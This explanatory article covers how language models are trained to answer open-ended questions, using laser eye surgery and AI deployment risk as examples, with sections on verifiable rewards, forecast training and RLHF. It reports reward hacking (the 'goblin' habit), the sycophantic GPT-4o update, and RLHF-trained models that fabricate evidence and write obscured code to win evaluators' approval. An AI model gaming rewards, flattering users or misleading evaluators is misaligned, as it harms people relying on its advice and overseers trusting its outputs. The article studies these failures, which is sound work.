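# Training machine learning to answer open-ended questions, such as whether to have a medical procedure or what risks an AI deployment carries

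## What makes a question open-ended, and what training requires

A question is open-ended when a large part of the task is working out what counts as a good answer, and no simple measurement settles this. Examples include whether to have a particular medical procedure and what risks an AI system would carry if a company deployed it. People now ask such questions of language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Developers improve these programs by scoring their answers and adjusting the program towards those that score well. This works well when answers are easy to score, but there is no obvious way to score an answer to an open-ended question.

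Andreas Stuhlmüller, president and founder of the research organisation Ought, described this problem in a 2019 talk built around a single example. A person who wears glasses is wondering whether to have laser eye surgery (LASIK) or to go on wearing them. A really good answer would take in the facts, such as how risky the operation is and what it costs, and also the person's own preferences and the weight they give to different kinds of reasons. Plenty of experts could help. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a written version that Stuhlmüller prepared shortly after the talk and says he probably endorses more than the transcript, lists doctors, people who have had the operation, strangers on the internet who know relevant facts and, eventually, machines. (The talk dates from a conference for people in the effective altruism movement. Ought (2019) announced the edited transcript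 on 1 August of that year, which points to the San Francisco meeting that *EA Global* held on 21–23 June.)

The problem is difficult because Stuhlmüller also assumes that none of these experts cares about the person asking. They care only about the score the asker gives their answer. For a human expert, that score might be a payment, and for a machine it is a number used in training. Can the asker arrange the scoring so that these experts help as much as an expert who did care?

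This description is unfair to doctors, and Stuhlmüller grants that people care about much besides money and that a full solution would have to assume more about the experts. He starts by assuming less because a scheme that doesn't depend on goodwill should work for a wide range of experts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the organisation's work in the same terms, as delegating open-ended thinking to experts who are only trying to do well on a clear feedback signal. Milder versions of the problem are common. Someone who funds cancer research wants the researchers to rule out dead ends quickly. The researchers want that too, but they also want papers, citations and a career, and ruling out a dead end does little to help them get these.

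### Closed and open-ended tasks

Stuhlmüller explains open-ended tasks by contrasting them with tasks that anyone can judge by their result. Counting the territory on a Go board shows who won, comparing a company's revenue over time shows whether it increased, and checking whether Bob paid for a book shows whether a salesman persuaded him to buy it.

He contrasts these with designing a great board game, increasing the value that a company creates for society, and finding a book that will help Bob. A great board game should presumably be fun and perhaps also bring people together, but then someone has to say what fun and bringing people together mean. Which book would help Bob depends on what he most needs help with and which kinds of help he would welcome.

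The two lists differ in whether the goal comes with a way to measure success. They don't differ by difficulty, since Go is extremely hard to play well even though a child can learn to count the score. They don't differ by subject matter either, since the same Bob and the same bookshop appear on both. This is also why the two are easy to confuse in practice. A bookseller who sets out to find Bob a helpful book, but records only sales, will gradually get better at selling books.

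### How training uses a score

The kind of training at issue here is reinforcement learning, and its basic loop is short.

1. A developer trains a model on a large body of text, and usually also on examples of good answers, until it can produce a plausible answer to most questions.
2. The model receives a question and writes one or more answers. Researchers call the model at this stage the *policy*, because they treat it as a rule for producing answers.
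3. A *judge*, which may be a person or another model, scores or compares the answers. The number that training assigns to each answer as a result is its *reward*.
4. The training software adjusts the policy so that answers with a high reward become more likely and answers with a low reward less likely. The loop then returns to step 2 with another question.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives much the same account of how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The reward combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI says that choosing these signals is difficult and that their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

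A toy calculation shows what the training loop takes into account. Suppose the policy, asked about laser surgery, recommends against it with probability 0.6 and in favour with probability 0.4, and the judge gives the first answer a reward of 0.5 and the second 0.9. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the average rises to 0.78, so the policy has improved by the only measure in the calculation. Whether the operation would suit this person affects the result only through the judge's two rewards, and the result would be the same if the judge preferred the second answer for its cheerful tone. Stuhlmüller's unfriendly assumption about experts is closer to the truth for a model at this stage of training than for a doctor, because the asker's interests affect the policy only as far as the reward reflects them.

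So the training loop needs a reward for each answer, soon enough to use in the next adjustment, and the reward has to be higher for better answers. The final count in a game of Go meets these requirements. For most other tasks, developers use a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what they really want. Stuhlmüller's example is Facebook's news feed, which the company tuned to hold people's attention because it could measure attention but not the feed's value to the reader. A proxy can work well for a long time, but problems start when heavy training exploits cases where a higher score on the proxy doesn't serve the real goal. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the reward was meant to measure.

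OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small and harmless case. The company offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality and trained it with a reward meant to encourage a playful, bookish style. When staff later audited that reward, they found that in 76.2% of the datasets it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. The trained model then mentioned goblins more often. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward had applied only with the Nerdy setting, but the habit also spread to answers written without it, partly because later training data included some model-written answers.

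The policy learned to overuse the word "goblin" although nobody had asked for it and the policy had no need to plan to exploit the reward. By chance, some playful answers contained the word and the reward favoured them, so repeated training made the word more common. The company caught the problem because the word is conspicuous and a computer can count it. In advice about eye surgery, the equivalent might be a confident tone or a long list of considerations that looks thorough, and a reader would find either much harder to recognise as padding.

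### Three obstacles

Stuhlmüller gives three reasons why a good reward is hard to find for open-ended questions. The results of following an answer come late or never, the person asking knows less than whoever answers, and what makes an answer good depends partly on the asker's values.

| Obstacle | "Should I have laser eye surgery?" | "What are the risks of deploying this AI system?" |
|---|---|---|
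| The result comes late or never | Savings on glasses build up over years, and the person never sees how life would have gone with the other choice. | Harm may take years to appear, and a quiet first year does not prove that the risk was small. If the company holds the system back, nobody sees what it would have done. |
| The asker knows less than the answerer | Without medical training, the person cannot easily tell a sound claim about complications from an unsound one. | A manager or official may be unable to follow the technical evidence about how the system behaves. |
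| A good answer depends on values | One person detests wearing glasses, and another dreads even a tiny risk to their sight. | People disagree about which harms matter most and how much risk the benefits justify, and many of those who would bear the risk never asked the question. |

These obstacles often occur together, but removing one does not remove the others. If the person in glasses is an eye surgeon, the gap in knowledge mostly disappears, but the surgeon still has to wait years to see how the operation turns out and still has to decide how much of a nuisance glasses are. With a perfect forecast of the medical outcome, the person would know how likely dry eyes are and how long they would last, but would still have to decide whether dry eyes are worse than glasses. Ought's early experiments kept only the gap in knowledge. Participants judged answers about an article they had not read,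 and the questions had right and wrong answers.

Stuhlmüller points out that outcomes can take ten years or longer, and that even then people may struggle to say whether they were good. A patient who is glad of an operation a decade later may have been well advised, or may have had poor advice and good luck. A single result is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the advice, and the loop described above would reward poor advice that happened to turn out well as much as good advice.

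If the asker can't check the results of an expert's answer, the natural alternative is to judge the reasoning. But people consult experts because experts know more than they do, so the asker can't fully check the reasoning either. Stuhlmüller calls this a tricky situation, and his talk centres on it.

He illustrates it with two rival answers to the surgery question. One expert advises against the operation because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another advises in favour because, over ten years, the surgery will save more money and time than it takes. The two answers look equally good to someone without medical knowledge. Examining the reasons more closely is of limited help, because they don't disagree about any particular fact. The surgery could well produce those savings and also carry a risk that this person would find unacceptable. To choose between the answers,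 the asker would need the size of the risk (which takes expertise to estimate), the savings over a decade (which take time to confirm) and some idea of how many saved hours would make up for a given chance of damaged sight, which medical textbooks don't provide.

Other questions on the same subject are easy to score. Stuhlmüller asks which factors people discuss in the ten most relevant posts about the decision on Reddit, a discussion website. One expert lists appearance, cost and risk of complications, and another lists fraud and cancer risk. Anyone can read the ten posts and reward the list that matches them better. But this check only shows what the posts contain, and the people who wrote them may have missed the most important factor.

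He proposes extending training from questions that an asker can score to questions that they cannot through *factored evaluation*, which splits the judgement of a hard answer into small questions that someone can check separately. Other approaches use people's ratings of whole answers as the reward, or have a model grade answers against an expert's checklist, known as a rubric. All of these are proxies in the sense above, because they replace a measurement that nobody has with one that somebody can make, and a high score on any of them may not mean a good answer. Ought later moved further from relying on results, arguing in a 2022 account of Elicit, its AI research assistant, for supervising the steps of a system's reasoning, because results are unavailable for long-term questions and systems may learn to game whatever outcome measure their developers choose.

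### The position in 2019, and what has changed

Stuhlmüller said in his talk that, as of 2019, researchers knew how to train machine learning systems only where they had clear metrics or could easily give feedback on the output. For comparison, he cited the generation of realistic-looking faces as a recent success. Ought's written version of the talk says that machine learning was not yet advanced enough to answer complex questions in ordinary language, so human participants played the experts in Ought's experiments.

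The statement about ability is out of date. Language models now answer both of his example questions fluently and at length. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT healthcare questions every day, and such questions make up over 5% of all messages to it worldwide. These are the company's own figures, from a document that also argues for wider use of AI in medicine, but independent survey research also suggests that the practice has become common. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center report, finds that Americans use chatbots for purposes ranging from diagnosing themselves to learning more about what a doctor has told them. Nearly all of these users find the information helpful.

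Developers can train a model to produce answers to open-ended questions, and people like many of those answers. But a person who finds an answer helpful is usually in the position of the asker in Stuhlmüller's example, without the results or the knowledge to check the reasoning. Their approval is stronger evidence that the answer convinced them than that it was good. A judge who cannot tell a good answer from a merely convincing one will reward them equally, or reward the merely convincing one more if it is slightly more persuasive. Training then makes the model more convincing, whether or not its advice improves.

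OpenAI ran into a version of this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Among several changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the reward that had kept such behaviour in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably made things worse. Someone eager to stop wearing glasses, for example, might give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages eye surgery. Before the launch, the company's standard tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later,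 on 28 April.

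## Training on results that can be checked or that arrive later

The thumbs-up reward behind the GPT-4o update measured whether users liked an answer. One way to avoid relying on people's approval is to train only on questions whose answers either can be checked by a computer or will become known later. The question of whether to have laser eye surgery seems close to the second kind, since a patient who has the operation eventually finds out how it went.

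### Rewards from an automatic check

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) keeps the training loop described earlier but replaces the judge with an automatic check. A developer collects questions with known answers, such as competition problems in mathematics. The policy writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a specified place. A short program compares that answer with the stored one and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes this right-or-wrong reward as the standard choice for training models to reason. For programming problems, the check runs the policy's code against a set of tests.

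*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) attributes the success of this method to a reward that is reliable and that the policy cannot directly manipulate. For example, a cheerful tone does not earn a wrong sum a higher reward. Checking an answer also takes very little compute and gives an immediate result, so the training loop can run many thousands of times.

These checks have faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls comparing final answers "simple but brittle", because a policy may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a form that the program doesn't recognise. Developers therefore add software that simplifies expressions before comparing them. Tests for code cover only the cases that their author thought of. A policy also gets the full reward if it reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out. According to the textbook, the reward can be imperfect as long as it is reliable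 enough that raising it improves performance on the real task. Developers can usually build such a reward for mathematics and code.

### Comparing several answers to one question

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing what reward to expect. Almost every attempt at an easy problem earns it, while a single success on a hard problem may be worth learning a lot from. Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), now a common training method, instead compares the rewards of several answers to the same question.

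1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, say four.
2. The check gives each answer its reward.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's own reward. The difference is that answer's *advantage*.
4. The software makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose one answer in four is right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If three of the four are right, each right answer gets only 0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the policy nothing. (The original version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, a step that some later projects leave out.)

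This dependence on differences within the group may explain a result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). Training a very small language model to answer questions with a search tool raised its average rate of exactly correct answers from 9% to between 27% and 31% in comparable runs. Two of the three rewards tried gave partial credit. The third gave credit only for an exact match, and it did worst in every one of those runs, even at producing exact matches. An all-or-nothing reward leaves more groups with no differences to learn from. The paper proposes this explanation but does not establish it.

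GRPO can use any number as a reward. It can rank four answers about eye surgery just as it can rank four answers to an equation, provided that something scores them. Developers now also use it with scores from a model that grades answers against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls these scores semi-verifiable rewards.

### Forecasts and the Brier score

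Training on forecasts is the closest thing to RLVR outside mathematics and code. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability", because a forecast can be checked, but only after the outcome is known.

A forecast is usually a probability, and the most common way to score one is the *Brier score*, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

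The Brier score is useful because honesty minimises its expected value. Let *p* be the event's true probability. The expected score is then

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster cannot affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. A score based on the logarithm of the forecast also has this property.

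The right-or-wrong reward used in mathematics lacks this property. Someone who thinks rain has a 60% chance maximises that reward by answering "rain", and loses nothing by sounding certain. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) therefore describes it as an incentive to guess when unsure, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained on it will become overconfident. Overconfidence would matter a lot to someone considering surgery, who needs to know whether the chance of an unlikely complication is 2% or one in a million.

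Even a proper score favors honest forecasts only on average. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* gives the example of a die roll. The honest forecast for a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, that forecast scores 0.69 while a false claim of certainty scores a perfect 0. Over many rolls, the honest forecast averages 0.14 and the false one 0.83. A single training step can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction, and correcting this takes a large number of questions.

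### Experiments on resolved questions

Waiting for events to happen would make training very slow. Researchers instead use past events that happened after the model's training text ends, so the model still has to predict them.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label* with Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. They trained it on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and business, which software had written from dated news reports. The model saw only news from before the date of each forecast, and a separate model with access to later news determined what had happened. Qwen3-32B reasoned through each question four separate times, ending each time with a probability, and GRPO compared the logarithmic scores of those probabilities.

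The researchers tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped only slightly, which suggests that training did more than smooth out random variation. The researchers all work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose software generates such questions.

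Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, moved away from yes-or-no questions because a model that reasons badly gets about half of them right, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. They used questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. Their software drafted 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles, and filters cut these to 52,183. One filter removed hints that gave the answer away, and without it the model got worse at forecasting.

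The model had to give an answer and its confidence *q* in that answer. A right answer scored 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scored −*q*², a form of the Brier score, and the model received a separate reward for being right. Rewarding only accuracy damaged calibration. Rewarding only the Brier part made the model explore less on hard questions, perhaps because an answer given with zero confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, was competitive with much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025.

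A model can appear to predict an event that its training text already described, so *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing on questions that are still unresolved during training. Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after Qwen3's release in April 2025 because its makers give no official end date for its training text. The test by Turtel and colleagues starts in February 2025, and their model's training text may have included some of the events. The model had the same text before its forecasting training, which makes comparing the two versions fairer, but the forecasting training could also have improved the model's use of information from that text.

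### How the forecasts compare with people's

AI forecasts improved quickly in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI systems could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

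The July claim met strong objections. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, points out that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. Good Judgment suspects some systems of copying betting-market prices, which many ForecastBench questions include. Dominus (2026) tested this by comparing 527 entrants with the prices they had been given. None beat those prices after he corrected for the number of tests. The entrants included the superforecasters, so the result weakens the benchmark as a test of independent judgement for both people and machines.

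*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a newer and more direct comparison. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. The best AI systems therefore now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

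It is less clear how much of this progress comes from training on resolved events. The Hindustan Times article attributes much of it to better general-purpose models, to which developers add tools for finding and weighing evidence. The winner of the Metaculus Cup spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building his system. The experiments above are better evidence about the training method than the tournaments, which are more useful for judging how good the forecasts have become.

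Either way, such a system could help the person in glasses. "If I have the operation, how likely am I to have dry eyes six months later?" is a forecasting question, and the answer can be scored against whether the patient has dry eyes then. "Should I have the operation?" is harder to score, even leaving aside what the patient values.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Let *Y*(1) stand for how well this person's life would go after surgery, and *Y*(0) for how well it would go with glasses. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. The advice to have surgery is good if *Y*(1) is higher than *Y*(0), but only one of the two happens. Suppose the person has the operation and later rates the result at 8 out of 10. The advice was good if glasses would have led to a 6, and bad if they would have led to a 9. The patient's file contains only the 8, so a reward based on the file would be the same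 whether the advice was good or bad.

*Narrow Decision Models* describes the same gap in a simpler setting. Sending a message to one department shows whether that department was the right one, but not which one would have been right if it wasn't. Reinforcement learning can cope with this if it can try different options on many similar cases and compare the averages. In medicine, this means a randomised trial, in which chance decides who has the operation. A trial can estimate the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) across its participants, but the effect on any one of them may differ.

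Ordinary patient records give much weaker evidence, because patients and surgeons choose who has surgery. Suppose an operation causes complications in 1% of people with suitable eyes and 5% of people with unsuitable eyes. Surgeons turn away most people with unsuitable eyes, so that group makes up only a tenth of those operated on. The overall complication rate in the records is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. A policy that learns to say 1.4% is perfectly calibrated for past patients, but it badly underestimates the risk for someone with unsuitable eyes whom it encourages to have the operation. Recording the condition of each patient's eyes would solve this problem, but it would not help with unrecorded differences, such as how much each patient hated wearing glasses or how carefully they used their eye drops.

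Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes a similar distinction in politics. A forecaster may correctly predict a bad economy if the Democrats win an election, because a bad economy makes people vote for them. The prediction coming true would not show that a Democratic victory harms the economy. One suggestion is to have an AI system make many conditional forecasts, holding everything fixed except who wins. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has measured how well it works. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both outcomes, which they cannot do with patients.

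### Rare complications and distant results

Suppose that a fair trial is possible and the only question is whether one technique has a complication rate of 1% and another a rate of 2%. Researchers usually want a *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and a *significance level* of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. A standard formula for the number of people in each group is

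*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to that significance level and that power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, this gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people per group and 4,600 altogether. For complications a tenth as common, at 0.1% and 0.2%, each group needs about 23,500.

The Brier score has the same problem during training. If the true complication rate is 2%, a policy that predicts 2% has a better expected score than one that predicts 1%, but only by 0.0001. The 1% prediction scores better for the 98 patients in 100 who have no complication, and the 2% prediction is ahead on average only because it loses less on the other two. A training run with a few hundred patients could easily include too few complications for the 2% prediction to score better, and would then reward the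 policy for understating the risk.

Some results also take years to arrive. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, events settled the questions within days or several weeks, and the Metaculus Cup has a horizon of about four months. AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them properly over years, the timescale that matters to someone comparing surgery with a decade of glasses.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

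Forecast training normally assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes they use as independent of the model, which is reasonable for elections and court cases when the forecasts stay inside a training run. But advice about a deployment is meant to change what happens.

Suppose a company asks a model in training whether its new AI system will cause a serious incident in the first year. The model puts the chance at 30% and identifies a particular flaw. The company repairs the flaw, and no serious incident occurs. The warning gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, while a careless forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001. Rewarding the model this way over many deployments trains it to reassure people, most strongly where companies take warnings seriously.

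A forecast that depends on a condition, such as how likely an incident is if the company deploys the system unchanged, can be checked only if the company does so. Companies are more likely to go ahead unchanged when the warning was mild, so the severe warnings, which most need checking, would tend to drop out of the training data. Records of AI incidents have a related limitation because they leave out harms that somebody prevented.

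### Whether skill carries over

Developers might still train a policy on checkable questions and hope it improves on questions that can't be checked. If practice at mathematics teaches careful reasoning, the policy might reason more carefully about surgery too.

Research on this hope began with questions that had known answers. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model learns from the faulty labels of a weaker one. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, so it did more than copy the weaker model's mistakes. The method worked much less well for predicting which chat answers people prefer, the task closest to open-ended advice. Studies of *easy-to-hard generalisation* trained models on easy questions, such as school science, and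 tested them on harder ones at university level. The models often did nearly as well as models trained on the hard questions.

More recently, Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast news and found that its improved calibration carried over to other benchmarks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants well-calibrated probabilities about medical risks. But measuring calibration requires knowing which answers were right, so they could show the improvement only on questions whose answers can be checked.

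Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, directly tested transfer to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of the same small model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. For each copy, the reward came either from a check against known answers or from a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. To score conversation, another model compared each copy's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each copy won.

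| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Mathematics (MATH500, % correct) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2, % won) | Conversation (Arena-Hard, % won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics problems, automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone made the model much better at conversation, which supports the idea that some skill carries over, but the improvement then levelled off. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checked answers, had a win rate of only 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about half that of a model trained on chat prompts with a reward model. The model trained only on chat did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, even though its reward never used a known answer. Yin and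 colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness.

The comparison favors the reward model, because it rewards the policy for answers that people tend to prefer and the conversation tests measure something very similar. Yin and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for answer length and formatting. It also remained, though smaller, when a different model judged the answers. Neither check shows whether the preferred answers contained better advice. The model trained on mathematics could give sounder advice about eye surgery than the one trained on chat and still score lower on both tests.

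## Training on what people rate highly

In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the model that did best at conversation got its reward from a model of what people prefer. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers can use it on any question, including whether to have laser eye surgery, because it only requires people to say which of two answers is better and doesn't require a known answer.

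### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF has three stages.

1. People read a question with two answers and choose the one they think is better.
2. The developer fits a reward model to many thousands of these choices.
3. The policy trains against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

The second stage usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

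P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Here *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of people will choose the answer with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula also works in reverse. If 70 people in 100 choose one answer, its reward is higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

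In the third stage, training maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one. This divergence measures how much the policies differ, and is zero when they give every answer the same probability. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this problem, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward. A larger β therefore produces a greater shift towards answers with high rewards.

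### What a lay rater's choice contains

A layperson can't tell which of the two answers in Stuhlmüller's talk is better, but still has to pick one when rating them. Someone tired of glasses may pick the answer that surgery pays for itself in ten years, because they hoped to hear it or because the specific figure sounds calculated. Someone afraid of operations may pick the warning about risks because it matches their fear.

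Suppose lay raters compare pairs of answers about eye surgery, where the answers in each pair differ in only one respect. The percentages in this table are invented, and the other columns follow from them.

| Difference between the answers | Raters' choice | Reward gap | Information in one choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the advice | Sounder answer, 52% | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Length | Longer answer, 60% | 0.41 | 0.029 |
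| Tone | More confident answer, 65% | 0.62 | 0.066 |
| Agreement with the asker's hopes | Agreeing answer, 70% | 0.85 | 0.119 |

The last column measures how much a choice reveals about which answer had each quality, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (certainty). A choice gives roughly 100 times as much information about agreement as about soundness.

Raters may have to choose between a sound answer that is short, cautious and unwelcome and an unsound one that is long, confident and welcome. If the effects add up, the unsound answer leads by 1.87 − 0.08 = 1.79, and the formula predicts that 86% of raters will choose it. A policy that wrote each kind half the time before training would write the unsound kind 86% of the time after training with β = 1, and 97% with β = 2. This happens even though the raters in this example slightly prefer sound advice when all else is equal, choosing it 52% of the time.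 Hiring ten times as many raters would measure that 52% more precisely but would not raise it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. They also cite a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer website, which learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

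### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. They used tasks with known answers so they could measure both. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

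Training made people approve the models' output more often, while its accuracy barely changed. People also accepted far more of the wrong answers.

| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading | Model of people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
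| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so they weren't getting lazy. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests even when it was wrong.

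Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the reading experiment. The software had cut the passages so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the policy could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the version with general chat preferences and did not repeat the study with human raters, but their result shows that the original figures are a poor estimate of what RLHF does when the reward model has the information it needs.

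The faulty experiment is still informative about open-ended questions, because a layperson comparing two answers about eye surgery is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage, and a code change can't fix that. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

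### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI later admitted that none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch had measured sycophancy. Its expert testers did not explicitly flag it either, and some were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation: "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

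That feedback came from users clicking on answers to their own questions. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in three public collections of human comparisons, using another model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection by the AI company Anthropic, where paid workers played the part of users. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

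These preferences are small on average and were often strongest where the user was right, but they varied widely. When users made mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's raters preferred agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters had a 2.3-point preference against it. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank in Anthropic's collection. How much sycophancy a reward model learns therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do.

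Shapira and colleagues explain how training can amplify even a modest bias. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other questions, the same procedure made agreement less common. So RLHF can reduce sycophancy when the reward model scores good corrections higher, which is more likely for a well-known fact than for a judgement about someone's life.

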